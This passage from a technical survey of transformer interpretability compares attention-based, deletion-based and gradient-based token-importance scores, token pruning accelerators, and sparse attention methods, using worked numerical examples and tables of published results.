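Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changed as well. If a model stays 80 percent accurate while its average confidence rises from 80 to 95 percent, it has become overconfident by 15 percentage points. As Tropeano and colleagues removed layers, the Llama and Mistral models generally became less well calibrated, while the Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks.

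### Controls that would make a benchmark informative

For a benchmark result to count as evidence about what a model relies on, the experiment would need four controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random selection of equally many tokens | Any selection of that size would have worked |
| Reversed ranking | The benchmark hardly depends on which tokens remain |
| No retraining | The model learned to use whatever the rule left |
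| Comparison with the unpruned model's output | The pruned model reaches its answers differently |

The random selection has to match the scored one in more than size. Both rules should protect the same tokens, since protecting the prompt alone raised the result for random eviction from 45.9 to 87.4 percent. They should also both choose one set of tokens for all heads, or both choose a separate set for each head.

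The last control matters because a benchmark counts only right answers. If the unpruned model answers wrongly and the pruned one correctly, accuracy rises, but the surviving tokens cannot explain the original mistake. Even an unchanged answer can hide a large shift. Suppose the unpruned model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 and the pruned model gives it 0.60. Both count as correct. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kim and Park used to compare outputs, registers the difference:

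0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.33

It would be 0 if the two outputs were identical.

Wen, Gao and colleagues used random selection, a reversed ranking and a model without retraining, but they measured performance on the tasks instead of agreement with the unpruned model. Kim and Park compared outputs and included random selection, but not a reversed ranking. If a score passed all four tests, the tokens it selected would reproduce the model's output better than chance. To show that the model relied on a particular one of those tokens, researchers would still have to delete it.

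## Importance scores trained to predict deletion effects

Measuring the effect of deleting each token in a text takes one run of the model per token, so several groups have looked for scores that predict these effects with less computation. Some of these scores use only attention weights, and they can predict the effects much better than a plain sum of the weights does. The weights therefore contain information about deletion effects that summing them discards.

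### One learned coefficient per head

A plain sum gives every head an equal vote. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead gave each head its own coefficient and fitted the coefficients to the results of deletions. Their method, AT2, scores the parts of a prompt that may have influenced an answer. They call these parts sources, and a source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. For a source s, the score is:

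score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · A_ℓh(s)

Here A_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to all the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Each head has its own coefficient θ_ℓh, which is the same for every text. If all the coefficients are equal, the ranking is the same as with plain averaging.

Take the choice between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Suppose one head gives "keys" 0.90 and "cabinet" 0.05, while two others each give them 0.02 and 0.90. With equal coefficients of 1, "cabinet" leads by 1.85 to 0.94. With coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the others, "keys" leads by 1.80 to 0.28. (All these numbers are invented.)

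AT2 learns its coefficients in four steps:

1. It takes a text and the answer that the model wrote, and hides each source with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it.
2. It records the probability that the model now gives to the original answer.
3. It predicts this probability by adding the scores of the sources that remain.
4. It adjusts the coefficients so that, over many deletions, the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded values.

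Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which took about 64,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text). Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Running separate deletions for every text takes at least 32 passes to reach similar quality, so the trained method uses less computation overall after roughly 2,000 texts.

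Hiding half of the sources at random also helps with repeated information. If two sentences contain the same fact, the other copy is hidden half of the time, so each sentence gets about half of the credit.

### How well the learned scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores with two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer after deleting the k highest-scoring sources. It resembles comprehensiveness, with logarithms and a generated answer in place of a label:

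top-k drop = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the top k)

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, also tests the other sources. Researchers delete random sets of sources many times, predict each result by adding the scores of the remaining sources, and calculate the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. In this invented example, sources A, B and C have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer's probability is 0.90 with the full prompt.

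| Sources that remain | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The top-1 drop is log 0.90 − log 0.20 = 1.50, because A has the highest score and deleting it leaves B and C. The LDS is 0.8, because the scores put the first two rows in the wrong order. A method can do well on the top-k drop and badly on LDS if it finds the most important source but ranks the rest arbitrarily.

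The experiments tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about documents and summarized news, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where AT2 traced answers back to the model's own reasoning. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging of attention weights and a gradient-based score. It did about as well as running separate deletions for every text, even when that method used a substantial number of deletions.

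In earlier experiments, plain averaging had nearly matched separate deletions for some models, but it did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, this model read a football report and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to that statement, while averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Both methods used the same attention weights, so averaging failed because of how it combined them. AT2's large coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini are concentrated in the middle layers, so weighting all heads equally may dilute a few informative heads with many uninformative ones.

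Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself, so they seem to capture something about the model's heads that holds across tasks. But AT2 is trained on deletions and both measures use deletions, so the scores have the same limits as deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the whole distribution over next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the attention weights do not show which evidence favoured the word it wrote.

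Another experiment used AT2 to prune prompts from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question needs information from two passages among several distractors. The model answered once, AT2 scored the passages, and the model answered again using only the highest-scoring ones. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning by plain averaging or by 32 separate deletions per question.

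The result shows that the scores help find good evidence, which is slightly different from finding what the first answer relied on. If a distractor had misled the model, a faithful score would rank the distractor high, and pruning would keep it.

### Deleting one token at a time and starting again

AT2 hides many sources at once and gives each a fixed score. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür instead recalculated every score after each deletion. Their algorithm, greedy pruning, shortens a model's written solution to a problem as follows:

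1. It tries deleting each remaining token and calculates the log-probability of what is left.
2. It permanently removes the token whose deletion leaves the highest value.
3. It repeats both steps on the shortened solution until it reaches the target length.

Tokens are ranked by the order of their removal, with the most important removed last. By default, the log-probability covers the remaining solution and the answer, but an alternative version covers only the answer.

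Recalculating the scores matters when a solution repeats itself, because a statement can become essential once its duplicate is removed. Singh and Hakkani-Tür measured this change by using the scores from one stage to predict which tokens would be removed next. Recent scores predicted the next removals better than scores from the full solution. A fixed list of important tokens, such as one from a cumulative attention score, cannot represent these changes in importance.

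They then labelled the tokens in 1,000 solutions to grade-school word problems by role. Pruning kept numbers and mathematical symbols far more often than average. It removed pronouns and other referring words early, and it also removed mathematical words such as "twice" or "total" faster than average. It removed grammatical words, names, and phrases that organise the reasoning at close to the average rate.

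Part of this pattern may come from the default objective, because deleting a token also removes the token's own log-probability from the total. A token with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, and one with a probability of 0.90 contributes −0.1. If neither affects the rest of the text, the algorithm removes the less probable one first. Symbols in a calculation are often predictable, so the algorithm may keep them partly for that reason. The answer-only version does not have this effect, and it showed smaller differences between kinds of token.

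Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared greedy pruning with other rankings by training weaker models on the shortened solutions. At equal lengths, models trained on greedily pruned solutions were more accurate than those trained on solutions shortened using H2O's sum of attention, a trained classifier called TokenSkip, the predictability of each token, or random deletion. But every method, including random deletion, gave better results than no training. The test also measures which text another model learns from best, which may differ from what the original model relied on.

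The method requires a lot of computation. Shortening a 250-token solution by 30 percent takes about 16,000 forward passes, and processing about 8,000 such solutions took 20 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Singh and Hakkani-Tür describe the resulting ranks as a measure of how sensitive the probabilities are to deletion, and do not claim that the ranks faithfully explain the model's computation.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, had already identified a problem with searching for removable tokens, which they call hindsight bias. A search may find that the output survives without a word, but the model may still have used that word when processing the text. Their method, DiffMask, trains a small network that uses the model's hidden vectors to select which input tokens to replace with a learned blank. The training rewards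 this network for masking as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. DiffMask removes tokens to explain the model, and it aims to preserve the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct.

### What a correlation of 0.88 means

Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network to predict the deletion scores from greedy pruning with less computation. For each token, the network's input is the average attention the token receives from later tokens, with a separate value for each head. They used 200 solutions for training and 1,000 for testing. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the log-probability after deletion.

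The meaning of this correlation depends on how it was calculated, which the paper does not specify. It could be an average of the correlations within each solution, or a single correlation across the pooled tokens of all solutions. The default log-probability is a sum over the whole solution, so it is usually much lower for long solutions than for short ones. This invented example has three tokens in each of two solutions.

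| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual log-probability after deleting each token | −40, −41, −42 | −100, −101, −102 |
| Prediction | −42, −41, −40 | −102, −101, −100 |

The predictions reverse the order of the tokens in both solutions, so the correlation within each is −1. Yet the pooled correlation is above 0.99, because the predictions distinguish the long solution from the short one. A network could learn to distinguish them from attention alone, because each position in a longer solution divides its attention among more tokens, so the average token receives less.

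If the 0.88 correlation is an average within solutions, attention accounts for about 77 percent of the variation in the deletion scores of a solution's tokens, which would be strong evidence that attention contains the information needed to predict them. If the correlation is pooled across solutions, it may mostly reflect length. A within-solution average is somewhat more likely, because the training objective emphasised relative importance and the design follows AT2, which calculates its correlation separately for each text.

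Even on the first reading, the network may partly be predicting how surprising each token is, since that affects the log-probability after deletion. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also do not report the same correlation for H2O's sum or for a token's position, so the figure does not show how much the separate heads add. AT2 is better evidence on that point because it compares learned coefficients with equal ones.

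### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

Another way to avoid counting all heads equally is to select heads by how concentrated their attention is, without using any deletion results. Bogdan and colleagues did this for the reasoning model they studied. For each head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then ranked the heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest, and called those with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

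The ranking of heads by kurtosis was fairly stable, since scores from one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with those from the other half. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The correlation among randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so a large part of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Switching off receiver heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads, so the model relies on them. But their attention only weakly predicts the effects of replacing sentences.

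The receiver heads mostly attended to sentences that make plans, express uncertainty or check earlier steps, and gave little attention to calculations. Replacing sentences that plan or express uncertainty also had large effects. Greedy pruning instead preserved numbers and symbols. Bogdan and colleagues found a comparable contrast within their own study, where calculations changed the answer most when they interrupted a solution and made the model answer immediately.

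What happens after the removal can reconcile these results. If the model must answer at once, or if the rest of the text stays fixed, nothing replaces a missing calculation. A model that can continue writing can redo the calculation, but if it writes a different plan, the rest of its reasoning may change. A token or sentence can therefore be important under one kind of removal and dispensable under another, and a score trained on one kind will reflect importance under that kind.

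### Estimating removals from gradients

Like attention weights, gradients provide a signal of a token's importance that takes little compute. Let h be the vector at a token's position in some layer, and let g be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to h. Reducing h to zero should lower the log-probability by approximately g · h, the sum of the products of their entries. One backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, gives this estimate for all positions. Unlike an attention weight, the estimate can be negative.

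The estimate can fail when an effect levels off. Suppose a log-probability rises by 1 as a signal grows from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the signal's actual value is 2. The gradient there is zero, so the estimate is zero, although removing the signal would lower the log-probability by 1. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the actual value. Here the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, which gives the correct result, 2 × 0.5 = 1.

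Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared integrated gradients scores with the effects of removal. They asked models whether the author of a story was in the wrong, with or without a suggestion that the answer was yes. They then trained a small network to edit the residual stream at each position, so that the output with one prompt resembled the output with the other. They scored each edit with integrated gradients and removed selected edits one at a time. The table shows the median rank correlation between the scores and the effects of removal.

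| Score | Gemma model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, another gradient-based method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Each correlation covers only ten positions in a response, five with the largest integrated gradients and five chosen at random. Including the largest values makes a high correlation easier to reach, and the correlation was lower when computed over all positions. The experiment also removed trained edits inside the model, so it does not show how well integrated gradients predict the effect of deleting a word.

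The highest-scoring edits were often at line breaks, indentation and punctuation, or in the question itself. To check this in the original models, Im and colleagues replaced the vectors at such positions with vectors from the other prompt. This closed 16 percent of the gap between the two outputs in the Gemma model and 19 percent in the DeepSeek model, far more than replacing the same number of random vectors. A line break can therefore carry part of a suggestion's influence, but a reader who saw only the line break in a list of important tokens would not know what that influence was.

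### Necessary and sufficient hidden vectors

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, use gradients to estimate a model's reliance on each token of a written solution in both senses, necessity and sufficiency. Their method, MIST, works with the hidden vector at the token's position. Necessity is how much the answer's log-probability falls when zeros replace this vector. Sufficiency is how much the log-probability rises when this vector replaces the one at the last position of a prompt without the solution.

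Zhao and colleagues ran exact versions of both tests on 100 mathematics solutions with a small Qwen model. The two token rankings had an average correlation of −0.07, and their top 30 percent overlapped by 28 percent, about what chance would produce. The tests therefore largely disagreed about which tokens were important. MIST combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to necessity.

They also checked the gradient estimates against the exact tests. The estimated top 30 percent contained 72 percent of the true top 30 percent for necessity and 68 percent for sufficiency. These are good approximations, but they come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zeroing a hidden vector also differs from deleting a token, because other positions may already contain information from that token.

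Like Singh and Hakkani-Tür, Zhao and colleagues shortened solutions using several importance scores and trained models on the shortened versions. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with training on full solutions, averaged over five lengths. Their version of H2O adds the attention a token receives from the answer.

| Score | GSM8K, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | MATH-500, Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500, Llama 8B |
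|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4% | −1.3% | +5.3% | +1.2% |
| TokenSkip | −4.3% | −2.1% | −4.1% | −2.3% |
| Attention rollout | −35.1% | −28.8% | −4.2% | −2.6% |
| H2O | −45.2% | −32.6% | −6.7% | −6.6% |

The large losses on GSM8K are probably due to which tokens were removed. When half of the tokens remained, MIST kept 75 percent of the numbers and attention rollout kept 22 percent. A solution without most of its numbers is poor training material for arithmetic, whatever the original model relied on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, H2O reduced the small Qwen model's accuracy by 3.5 percent, less than TokenSkip's 4.3 percent. The trained models also shortened their solutions by different amounts (on Mistral, 13 percent with MIST and 23 percent with H2O), so the scores were not compared at equal solution lengths.

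### Pruning systems that imitate gradient scores

The gradient with respect to the answer can be computed only after the model has produced an output, which is too late for pruning. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*, therefore trained small networks between the layers to predict the product of gradient and hidden vector. Their system, SDTP, leaves the original model unchanged and removes the tokens with the lowest predicted scores. It prunes in ten stages and keeps 90 percent of the remaining tokens at each, so about 35 percent are left.

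With pruning, average accuracy on eight short tasks changed from 58.6 to 59.9 percent for Llama 2 and from 71.4 to 71.2 percent for Mistral. The gradient target contributed little to this result. On four of the tasks, Llama 2 averaged 66.8 percent when the pruning networks were trained with the target and 65.9 percent when they were trained without it. High accuracy after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the gradient scores identified what the model used.

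Yan, Hui and Xu, in *Attribution-Driven Adaptive Token Pruning for Transformers*, trained a similar predictor for text classifiers, with integrated gradients as the target. They argue that accumulated attention does not reflect a token's true contribution, because pruning by attention left accuracy well below the best selection they tested. Their method, AD-TP, also varies the number of tokens it keeps according to the complexity of each text. By default, they calculate integrated gradients in one step, which loses the benefit of averaging along a path, but using up to seven steps improved accuracy by less than one percent.

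The methods differ both in their cost for a new text and in how directly researchers have tested them against removals.

| Method | Computation for a new text | Test against removals |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (Im and colleagues) | gradients at 16 steps | yes, for trained edits |
| MIST (Zhao and colleagues) | two backward passes | yes, for hidden vectors |
| SDTP (Tao and colleagues) | small networks, under 1% of the model's computation | none |
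| AD-TP (Yan and colleagues) | a small predictor | none, only against integrated gradients |
| DiffMask (De Cao and colleagues) | a small network that reads hidden vectors | yes, on an artificial task with known answers |

AD-TP's predictor had a rank correlation above 0.75 with integrated gradients on two datasets, but this is weak evidence that it predicts deletion effects. If a predictor has a correlation of 0.75 with integrated gradients, and integrated gradients have a correlation of 0.60 with deletion effects, the correlation between the predictor and deletion effects could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.98. Narrowing that range requires comparing the predictor's scores directly with the effects of deletions.

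## Whole-token pruning compared with sparse attention

Wang and colleagues compare SpAtten with two earlier accelerators, A³ and MNNFast, and rate only SpAtten's pruning as interpretable. All three are processor designs that speed up attention by skipping some of the computation. SpAtten skips whole tokens, while A³ and MNNFast skip parts of the calculation within a single head, which in effect removes attention links.

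### What A³ and MNNFast remove

A³ drops keys whose estimated scores fall below a threshold. It roughly estimates each key's score by sorting the entries of all the key vectors in each dimension and multiplying a query with only a preset number of the largest and smallest entries. MNNFast calculates the attention weights as usual, then drops the value vectors of tokens whose weights fall below a threshold.

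In the earlier example of one head reading "film was dull", "dull" gave the three words weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the head's output was (1.03, 1.15). Suppose each accelerator drops "film", which has the smallest weight. Dropping its key raises the other weights to 0.27 and 0.73 and changes the output to (0.73, 1.27). Dropping its value leaves the other weights unchanged and changes the output to (0.67, 1.15). Either way, the first entry falls by about a third, because "film" has a large value vector. Other heads and later layers can still read "film".

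Wang and colleagues call SpAtten's pruning interpretable because a person can visualise it step by step. They don't measure interpretability or show which keys or values A³ and MNNFast keep for the same sentences. To compare the three accelerators fairly, one could count how many heads and queries still use each token in each accelerator, rank the tokens by this count, and run the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests on all three rankings.

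SpAtten also contains a version of MNNFast's step. After the softmax, each head drops a preset share of the value vectors, those with the smallest weights. A word that survives token pruning may therefore contribute nothing in some heads, and SpAtten's list of surviving words doesn't show this.

### Routes that stay open

The difference between removing a token and removing a link shows up in the routes that information can take. Suppose a left-to-right model with two layers and two heads per layer reads "not good film" and makes its prediction at "film". Leaving aside links from a position to itself, the content of "not" can reach the final vector at "film" in three ways:

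- "Film" attends to "not" in layer 1 and keeps the content in its residual stream. Either head can carry it, so this gives 2 routes.
- "Good" attends to "not" in layer 1, and "film" attends to "good" in layer 2. With two heads in each layer, this gives 4 routes.
- The content stays at the position of "not" during layer 1, and "film" attends to it in layer 2. This gives 2 routes.

The table shows how many of these eight routes remain after different removals.

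| Removal | Read by "film" in layer 1 | Through "good" | Read by "film" in layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Prune "not" before layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prune "not" after layer 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Cut "film" to "not" in one head of layer 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Cut "good" to "not" in one head of layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Pruning "not" after layer 1 removes every later route from its position. Cutting one link in one head leaves the same link in the other head, as well as the routes through "good". The number of remaining routes does not measure influence, because one route may carry most of the content and another almost none.

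The next table compares the methods, including H2O's version of cache eviction. The last column gives the most a person can conclude when a method removes something.

| Method | What it removes | For how long | What stays open | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token pruning (SpAtten) | a token's query, key and value in every head, and its feed-forward steps | all later layers | content that other positions took in earlier | no later layer read this position |
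| Cache eviction (H2O) | a token's key and value in one head | the rest of the generated text | other heads, and content already passed on | no later token read it in this head |
| Key pruning (A³) | one key in one head | one query | other queries, heads and layers | this query did not read the token in this head |
| Value pruning (MNNFast) | one value in one head | one query | other queries, heads and layers | the same, although the token's key still affected the other weights |
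| Sparse attention | all the links that a query does not select | one query in one layer | other queries and layers, and sometimes other heads | this query did not read the token there |

These conclusions all concern what the model did not read at some point. A token that a method keeps may or may not have affected the answer. Even a successful pruned run shows only that the remaining tokens, including the information they already carried from other tokens, were enough to produce it.

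### A list of tokens or a map of links

If SpAtten removes 70 percent of a 1,000-token text, a person can read the remaining 300 tokens in order. A map of attention links is much larger, because GPT-2-Small has about 72 million possible links for a text of that length. Keeping only 1 percent of them would still leave about 720,000.

A sparse attention map shows links between tokens, which a list of kept tokens omits. In the earlier example of "not a good film", pruning left only "good film", which suggests a positive review. A map of the same model's links could show that "good" attends to "not", and so explain how the model can still classify the review as negative.

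But the map is harder to read. A link in a late layer joins two positions whose vectors already contain content from other words, so a reader has to trace the links back through the earlier layers. Counting the links each token receives would turn the map back into a list, but this count is a kind of cumulative attention score, and in a left-to-right model it would again favour early tokens.

If most attention weights were exactly zero, there would be fewer paths to trace. Researchers have tested whether sparser attention is easier to interpret, and their results appear to contradict each other.

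### Sparse attention in text classifiers

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) extended Jain and Wallace's experiments to sparse attention. They used three two-class datasets: film reviews from IMDb, shorter review texts from SST, and newsgroup posts from 20News. An encoder, either a bidirectional LSTM or a transformer with two layers and one head, turned the words into vectors, and an attention layer combined them for classification.

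Meister and colleagues replaced the softmax in the attention layer with sparsemax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax finds the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. They also used sparsegen, an adjustable version in which a larger λ makes the weights sparser.

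Their first experiment examined how closely each encoder vector was tied to one word. They used gradients to estimate each word's share of the influence on a given vector, then calculated the entropy of these shares. They scaled the result so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. The averages are below.

| Encoder and attention | IMDb | 20News | SST |
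|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Meister and colleagues conclude that the relationship between vectors and words is far from one-to-one. A zero weight on the fifth vector therefore does not mean that the classifier ignored the fifth word.

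High entropy shows that a vector contains a mixture, but not that its own word is unimportant. In a 179-token review, a vector that owed half of its content to one word and the rest equally to all the others would still score 0.63. Five of the six entropy figures fell slightly with sparsemax, so they do not support Meister and colleagues' suggestion that sparse attention may encourage more mixing.

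Their second experiment tested whether sparse attention makes the classifier depend on fewer words. They found that influence on the prediction remained spread over many words at every level of sparsity. They also report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between the entropy of this influence and λ, which they define so that larger values mean sparser attention. They conclude that influence spreads further as attention becomes sparser. But a negative correlation would mean that it became more concentrated, so either the sign or the conclusion is wrong.

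Finally, they repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients and single-word deletions. The table gives Kendall's τ for softmax first, then sparsemax.

| Encoder and measure | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| LSTM, deletion | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
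| Transformer, deletion | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

Agreement between attention and word importance fell in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in five. The paper's claim that agreement is lower with sparser attention rests mainly on IMDb, where agreement declined as Meister and colleagues increased λ. The full results support the weaker conclusion that sparsity did not reliably make attention a better guide to the important words.

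Sparse attention agreed better with the importance of the encoder's vectors. On IMDb, the agreement with gradients rose from 0.77 to 0.98 for the LSTM and from 0.76 to 0.92 for the transformer. This is partly by construction, because a vector with a weight of zero can't affect the attention layer's output. Sparse attention therefore shows which internal positions the classifier uses at the end, but not which words those positions represent.

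Another of their experiments suggests how training can separate the two. They forced classifiers to use attention very different from the original. Accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they kept the LSTM's other parameters fixed, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained a new LSTM with the same requirement. They infer that the new model had moved information to different vectors, and suspect that training with sparse attention may do the same. They also cite a contrary result from Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made their own explanations of model decisions more useful.

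### Sparse attention in retrained language models

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained whole language models to use as few attention links as possible. They wanted to make the computation itself simpler so that researchers could follow it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey Draye co-wrote, lists this kind of training among methods that build interpretability into a model.

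The method adds a gate to every link. For a querying position i and another position j, the gate A_ij is either open (1) or closed (0), and the query and key determine the probability that it is open:

P(A_ij = 1) = σ(q_i · k_j)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gates then multiply the ordinary attention weights:

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own gate. In the "film was dull" example, the query-key products were 0, 2 and 4, so the gates to the three words would be open with probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. If the gate to "film" closes, the other two weights stay the same and the head's output becomes (0.67, 1.15), the same as when MNNFast drops the value of "film".

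Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. It automatically puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target, and more on prediction when the loss is above it. Draye and colleagues also train the sparse model to imitate the original model's output probabilities.

They applied the method to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and to OLMo with 7 billion.

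| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, which correspond to perplexities about 2 and 4 percent higher than the originals. The sparse OLMo model also largely kept its performance on benchmarks. In GPT-2, 0.22 percent is at most nine links per head for a 64-token text, so most positions attend to nothing in most heads.

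A head that can close all its gates no longer needs an attention sink. The share of attention on the opening token stayed high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but in the sparse version it fell sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer on. Removing the sink removes one source of misleading links from the map.

The texts were short, but a preliminary test suggests that the method can also work on longer ones. Draye and colleagues trained sparse and normal versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4 percent of its links. On two tasks of finding a planted item, it scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for the normal version.

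### Smaller circuits

To measure whether the sparse models were easier to interpret, Draye and colleagues compared their circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that produces most of a model's behaviour on a task. One of their tasks asks the model to continue "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", where any ending from 64 to 99 is correct. They found the circuit as follows:

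1. They ran the model on this sentence and on a version with the year changed to 1301, which allows lower endings.
2. They copied the activity of one attention head or link from the second run into the first, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right endings fell.
3. They ranked the components by this effect, kept the top ones and froze the rest.
4. They counted how many components they needed to keep 90 percent of the preference.

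The sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the original models' circuits. On a task that involved copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. The remaining heads also had a clearer pattern, in which each position attended to one earlier position at a fixed distance.

Another experiment examined how the word "large" leads the model to complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, this connection depended mainly on five heads, all of which read from the position of "large" and wrote directly to the final position. In the original model, it depended mainly on more than forty heads, which makes it much harder to explain.

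Some of the reduction in links is unavoidable, because a circuit cannot contain more links than the model uses. Link counts measure the size of an explanation, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Draye and colleagues did not ask people to interpret the circuits, and they did not compare how well the circuits predicted the model's mistakes.

The clearest example is a small experiment in which Draye and colleagues trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers and one head per layer, and they penalised one of them for using attention links. Both learned to add, but in the one trained without the penalty, information about each digit was spread over all positions, and the attention maps showed no obvious method of adding.

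The sparse transformer added much as a child does on paper. For 27 + 35 = 62, the position for the units of the answer reads the 7 and the 5 in the first layer, and the position for the tens reads the 2 and the 3. Since 7 + 5 is more than 9, the tens also need a carry, which the sparse transformer reads in the second layer. It reads a carry only when the sum requires one, so it would not need that link for 21 + 35.

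In this case a person can read the transformer's method directly from its attention links. But Draye and colleagues trained it with the sparsity penalty from the beginning, on a task with a well-known correct procedure. Their result shows that sparse attention can be easy to interpret, but it doesn't show that a sparse version of a large model usually will be.

### Why the results differ

Meister and colleagues asked which input words influence a prediction, and Draye and colleagues asked how many internal components produce it. Their findings can both be right, because a model can make a prediction using five attention heads that each read from a position containing a mixture of many words. The circuit would then be small, but the attention weights would still be a poor guide to which words influenced the prediction.

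Meister and colleagues made attention sparse where the classifier reads the encoder's vectors. By then, the encoder may already have spread each word's content over many positions, and sparse attention at the end cannot undo this. Draye and colleagues instead made attention sparse in every layer, which limits the mixing. With so few connections between positions, most positions probably keep more of their own word's content. Draye and colleagues do not report whether this happens, but the entropy measure from the classifier experiments could test it.

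Training may also matter. Meister and colleagues trained small classifiers from scratch, whereas Draye and colleagues started with pretrained language models, spent a week or more training each, and made them sparser without letting the loss rise above a set limit.

Neither study tests whether the links in a sparse language model predict the effect of deleting a word. A direct test would rank the input words by how many open routes connect each one to the answer, then delete the words one at a time. If deleting words with more open routes had larger effects, the links would also be a good guide to what the sparse model relied on.

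Even then, the result would apply to the sparse model and not necessarily to the original. Draye and colleagues found that the two versions of GPT-2 shared only about 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. They acknowledge that the retraining reorganises the computation and doesn't just remove unimportant links. SpAtten's examples have a similar problem because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models after adding pruning.

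The circuits in a sparse model explain the model people use if developers deploy the sparse model in place of the original. But if they keep the original in use and study a sparse copy, similar outputs are not enough to show that both models reach their answers in the same way.

### How DeepSeek's sparse attention selects tokens

Sparse attention is already part of widely used models, although developers adopted it for speed rather than interpretability. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its version in 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small scoring module called the lightning indexer, which decides which earlier tokens each query may read. For a query at position t and an earlier token s, the indexer's score is:

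I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

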